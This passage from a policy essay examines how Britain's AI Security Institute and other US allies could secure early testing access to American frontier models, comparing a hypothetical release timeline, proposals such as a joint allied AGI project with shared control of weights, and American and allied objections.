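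Exchanges can let in spies, as happened when Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos as a member of an allied mission. Placing foreign staff inside a developer would be harder still, since the June order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. AISI is also small. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Sending several of its best people to Washington might weaken the expertise that makes AISI a useful partner.

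### Something in return

What allies offer in return for AI access should be something the United States keeps needing, as it needed British intercepts.

AISI earns goodwill by giving away Inspect, its testing software, but this leaves Britain nothing to withhold. Vulnerability findings offer more leverage because each new model brings new vulnerabilities. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens by testing models before release. But Britain could hardly threaten to withhold these findings, since its own hospitals and banks use the same models.

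Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI specialise in neglected areas, including verification (checking that a developer or country is doing what it has promised with its AI) and identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They want AISI to work on these with ARIA, the government agency for high-risk research, and argue that its independence from both AI superpowers would make it an honest broker. This might give Washington a lasting reason to cooperate, but only if Washington wants to know what the work finds.

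American companies would value computing capacity, but Britain is badly placed to provide it. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that some data centres face waits of 15 years for a grid connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. They see more promise in British chip companies such as Fractile and OLIX, and in specialised models for science. Chatham House (2026), in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, adds health service data, which it thinks could support a strong medical research programme if Britain can overcome fragmented records and public mistrust. Britain would need years to turn these assets into bargaining power, and American buyers may acquire the companies first.

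### A new model with strong hacking ability

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March and finds that it is very good at breaking into computers. The developer plans to give the model to selected organisations on 1 April and to everyone on 15 April. The table compares what might happen under the executive order with what might happen if all six terms were in force.

| Date | Practice of 2026 | With the six terms |
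|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer tells the US government about the model | The developer tells AISI as well |
| 2 March | American agencies begin up to 30 days of testing | American agencies begin testing |
| 6 March | AISI may know nothing about the model | CAISI sends AISI a summary of the dangers |
| 11 March | American agencies continue alone | AISI begins its own tests, with an American colleague present |
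| 20 March | American agencies and companies repair the most urgent weaknesses | They also warn allied cyber agencies which repairs are urgent |
| 1 April | Selected organisations get the model, perhaps including AISI | Selected organisations get the model, including some allied hospitals and banks |
| 15 April | Everyone gets the model | Everyone gets the model, and AISI publishes its main findings |

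With the six terms, AISI would have five weeks with the model. Under the 2026 practice, it would have two at most. AISI estimates that two weeks is enough for its lightest round of tests but not for a thorough one, and the developer would have little time to fix any problems AISI found. If the developer skipped the selected release and launched publicly on 1 April, AISI might get no time with the model.

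The American agencies would still get a nine-day head start. If they found a serious weakness in classified systems, they could invoke an exception and delay AISI's access by two weeks, to 25 March. AISI would then have three weeks before general release, and British officials would already know roughly what to prepare for.

Suppose the president bars all foreign access on 20 March. AISI's testing stops under either arrangement, but under the six terms it already has the American summary and nine days of its own test results, which nobody can take back. Early access therefore protects an ally against withdrawal in a way that a promise of later access can't.

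### Proposals for wider arrangements

Most published proposals do not focus on testing rights. Some would make allies better customers. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, by Anton Leicht and three co-authors, describes how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes the case for middle powers to import American systems and describes how they should do it. In *Cut Off*, he warns that economic as well as security limits will restrict access to the best models. Better terms with Washington would not solve a shortage of computing power.

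Australian researchers have made a similar case for working with Washington. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia can't afford to compete and should try to influence how the United States shares models with its allies. Its *Sovereignty through managed dependence* points out that no Australian organisation was in the first group to use Mythos, and that a weaker model wouldn't be enough to fix the flaws Mythos could find. So defenders would need access to the model itself as well as AISI-style test results.

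Other proposals would have allies rely more on one another. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a British-Canadian partnership to deploy AI across both countries' economies and armed forces, including a jointly funded defence programme. Chatham House wants Britain to keep enough computing power at home to run critical AI services, and to pool demand for cloud services with its NATO allies. These plans would reduce the harm to Britain if the US withdrew access, but would not give it early access to American models.

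IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for AI that automates AI research, and on ways to verify compliance. This arrangement is closer to the nuclear working groups, because each country would contribute expertise on a narrow technical problem.

The most ambitious proposals would make allies co-owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public-private project. It argues that this could be more legitimate and secure than a project led by a technology company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would be a main incentive for countries to join.

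Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and decide most questions, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to build the models. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

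### Which terms would bind Washington?

A law limiting suspensions of access would bind a president more firmly than any of the other five terms. It could let developers challenge an unlawful order in court, which an ally might find difficult to do itself. But a president could claim an emergency, and the model might no longer be at the frontier by the time a court ruled. Congress could also repeal the law, and no agreement would protect allies if both Congress and the president wanted to end their access.

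Sharing by default, requiring advance notice and exchanging staff would make it politically and administratively harder for the United States to cut off allied access. A valuable contribution from allies in return would make it harder in practice, because the United States would lose something too. Security standards would remove one of its better reasons for withdrawing access, but not its ability to do so.

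Forethought's plan goes further by giving allies physical control. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that any six could unlock a model. The United States would therefore need five partners to use it. Six allies could in principle unlock it without the United States, although this would break the voting rules, which would let the Americans block a two-thirds majority.

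These safeguards would bind even a determined government, unless it had secretly kept a complete copy of the weights. Washington would be reluctant to accept them because they would be so binding. Forethought argues that Washington might still agree in order to share costs, attract foreign talent and secure its chip supply, especially if its leaders believed that AI was about to improve explosively. Forethought advises the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating, since together they could bargain harder, for example by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment.

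### American objections

Stronger terms would reduce US leverage. Axios describes frontier models and chips as "new instruments of American influence", and a president may not want to give up the ability to withhold them. But under the six terms, Washington would keep control of the weights, and American companies could still decide where to sell. Washington would mainly give up the power to deny allies a warning, which is awkward to bargain with when the same attackers threaten the United States and its allies. The terms would also make foreign customers more willing to build on American AI, because they will hesitate if they think Washington may switch it off.

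Officials also want time to secure American systems first. A few weeks is reasonable, but the work has no natural end. The executive order is meant to protect not only classified networks but also rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, many of which will always have something left to repair. Allies need a fixed limit on the head start, or they could wait indefinitely for access.

The objection about leaks is harder to answer. Every added tester is someone a spy could recruit, and no security standard removes that risk. The best reply is that testers don't hold the weights, so a traitor at AISI could reveal damaging techniques but could not easily steal the model.

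### Allied objections

Critics in allied countries may think better terms would deepen their countries' dependence. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calls European scepticism about relying on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. Chatham House thinks that a British strategy based on closeness to Washington alone "looks less sensible with every passing day". But firmer testing rights would not require allies to buy American models. The danger is that ministers treat a good agreement as a reason to stop investing in alternatives.

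An ally might also withhold criticism to keep its privileged access. Private evaluators face the same pressure. In *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor argues that safety organisations should not hold back complaints about poor access merely to spare companies extra requests. A government has more to lose, because annoying the US government could also affect its defence and trade.

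British officials have spoken out at times. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, according to Stan. Butcher reports that ministers were preparing to call for international AI regulation just as the White House restored access. But nobody outside government can know how many criticisms officials kept to themselves. An agreement could reduce the pressure to stay quiet by letting AISI publish its main findings after the developer has had a fixed time to fix the weaknesses, even if the findings embarrass the developer or Washington.
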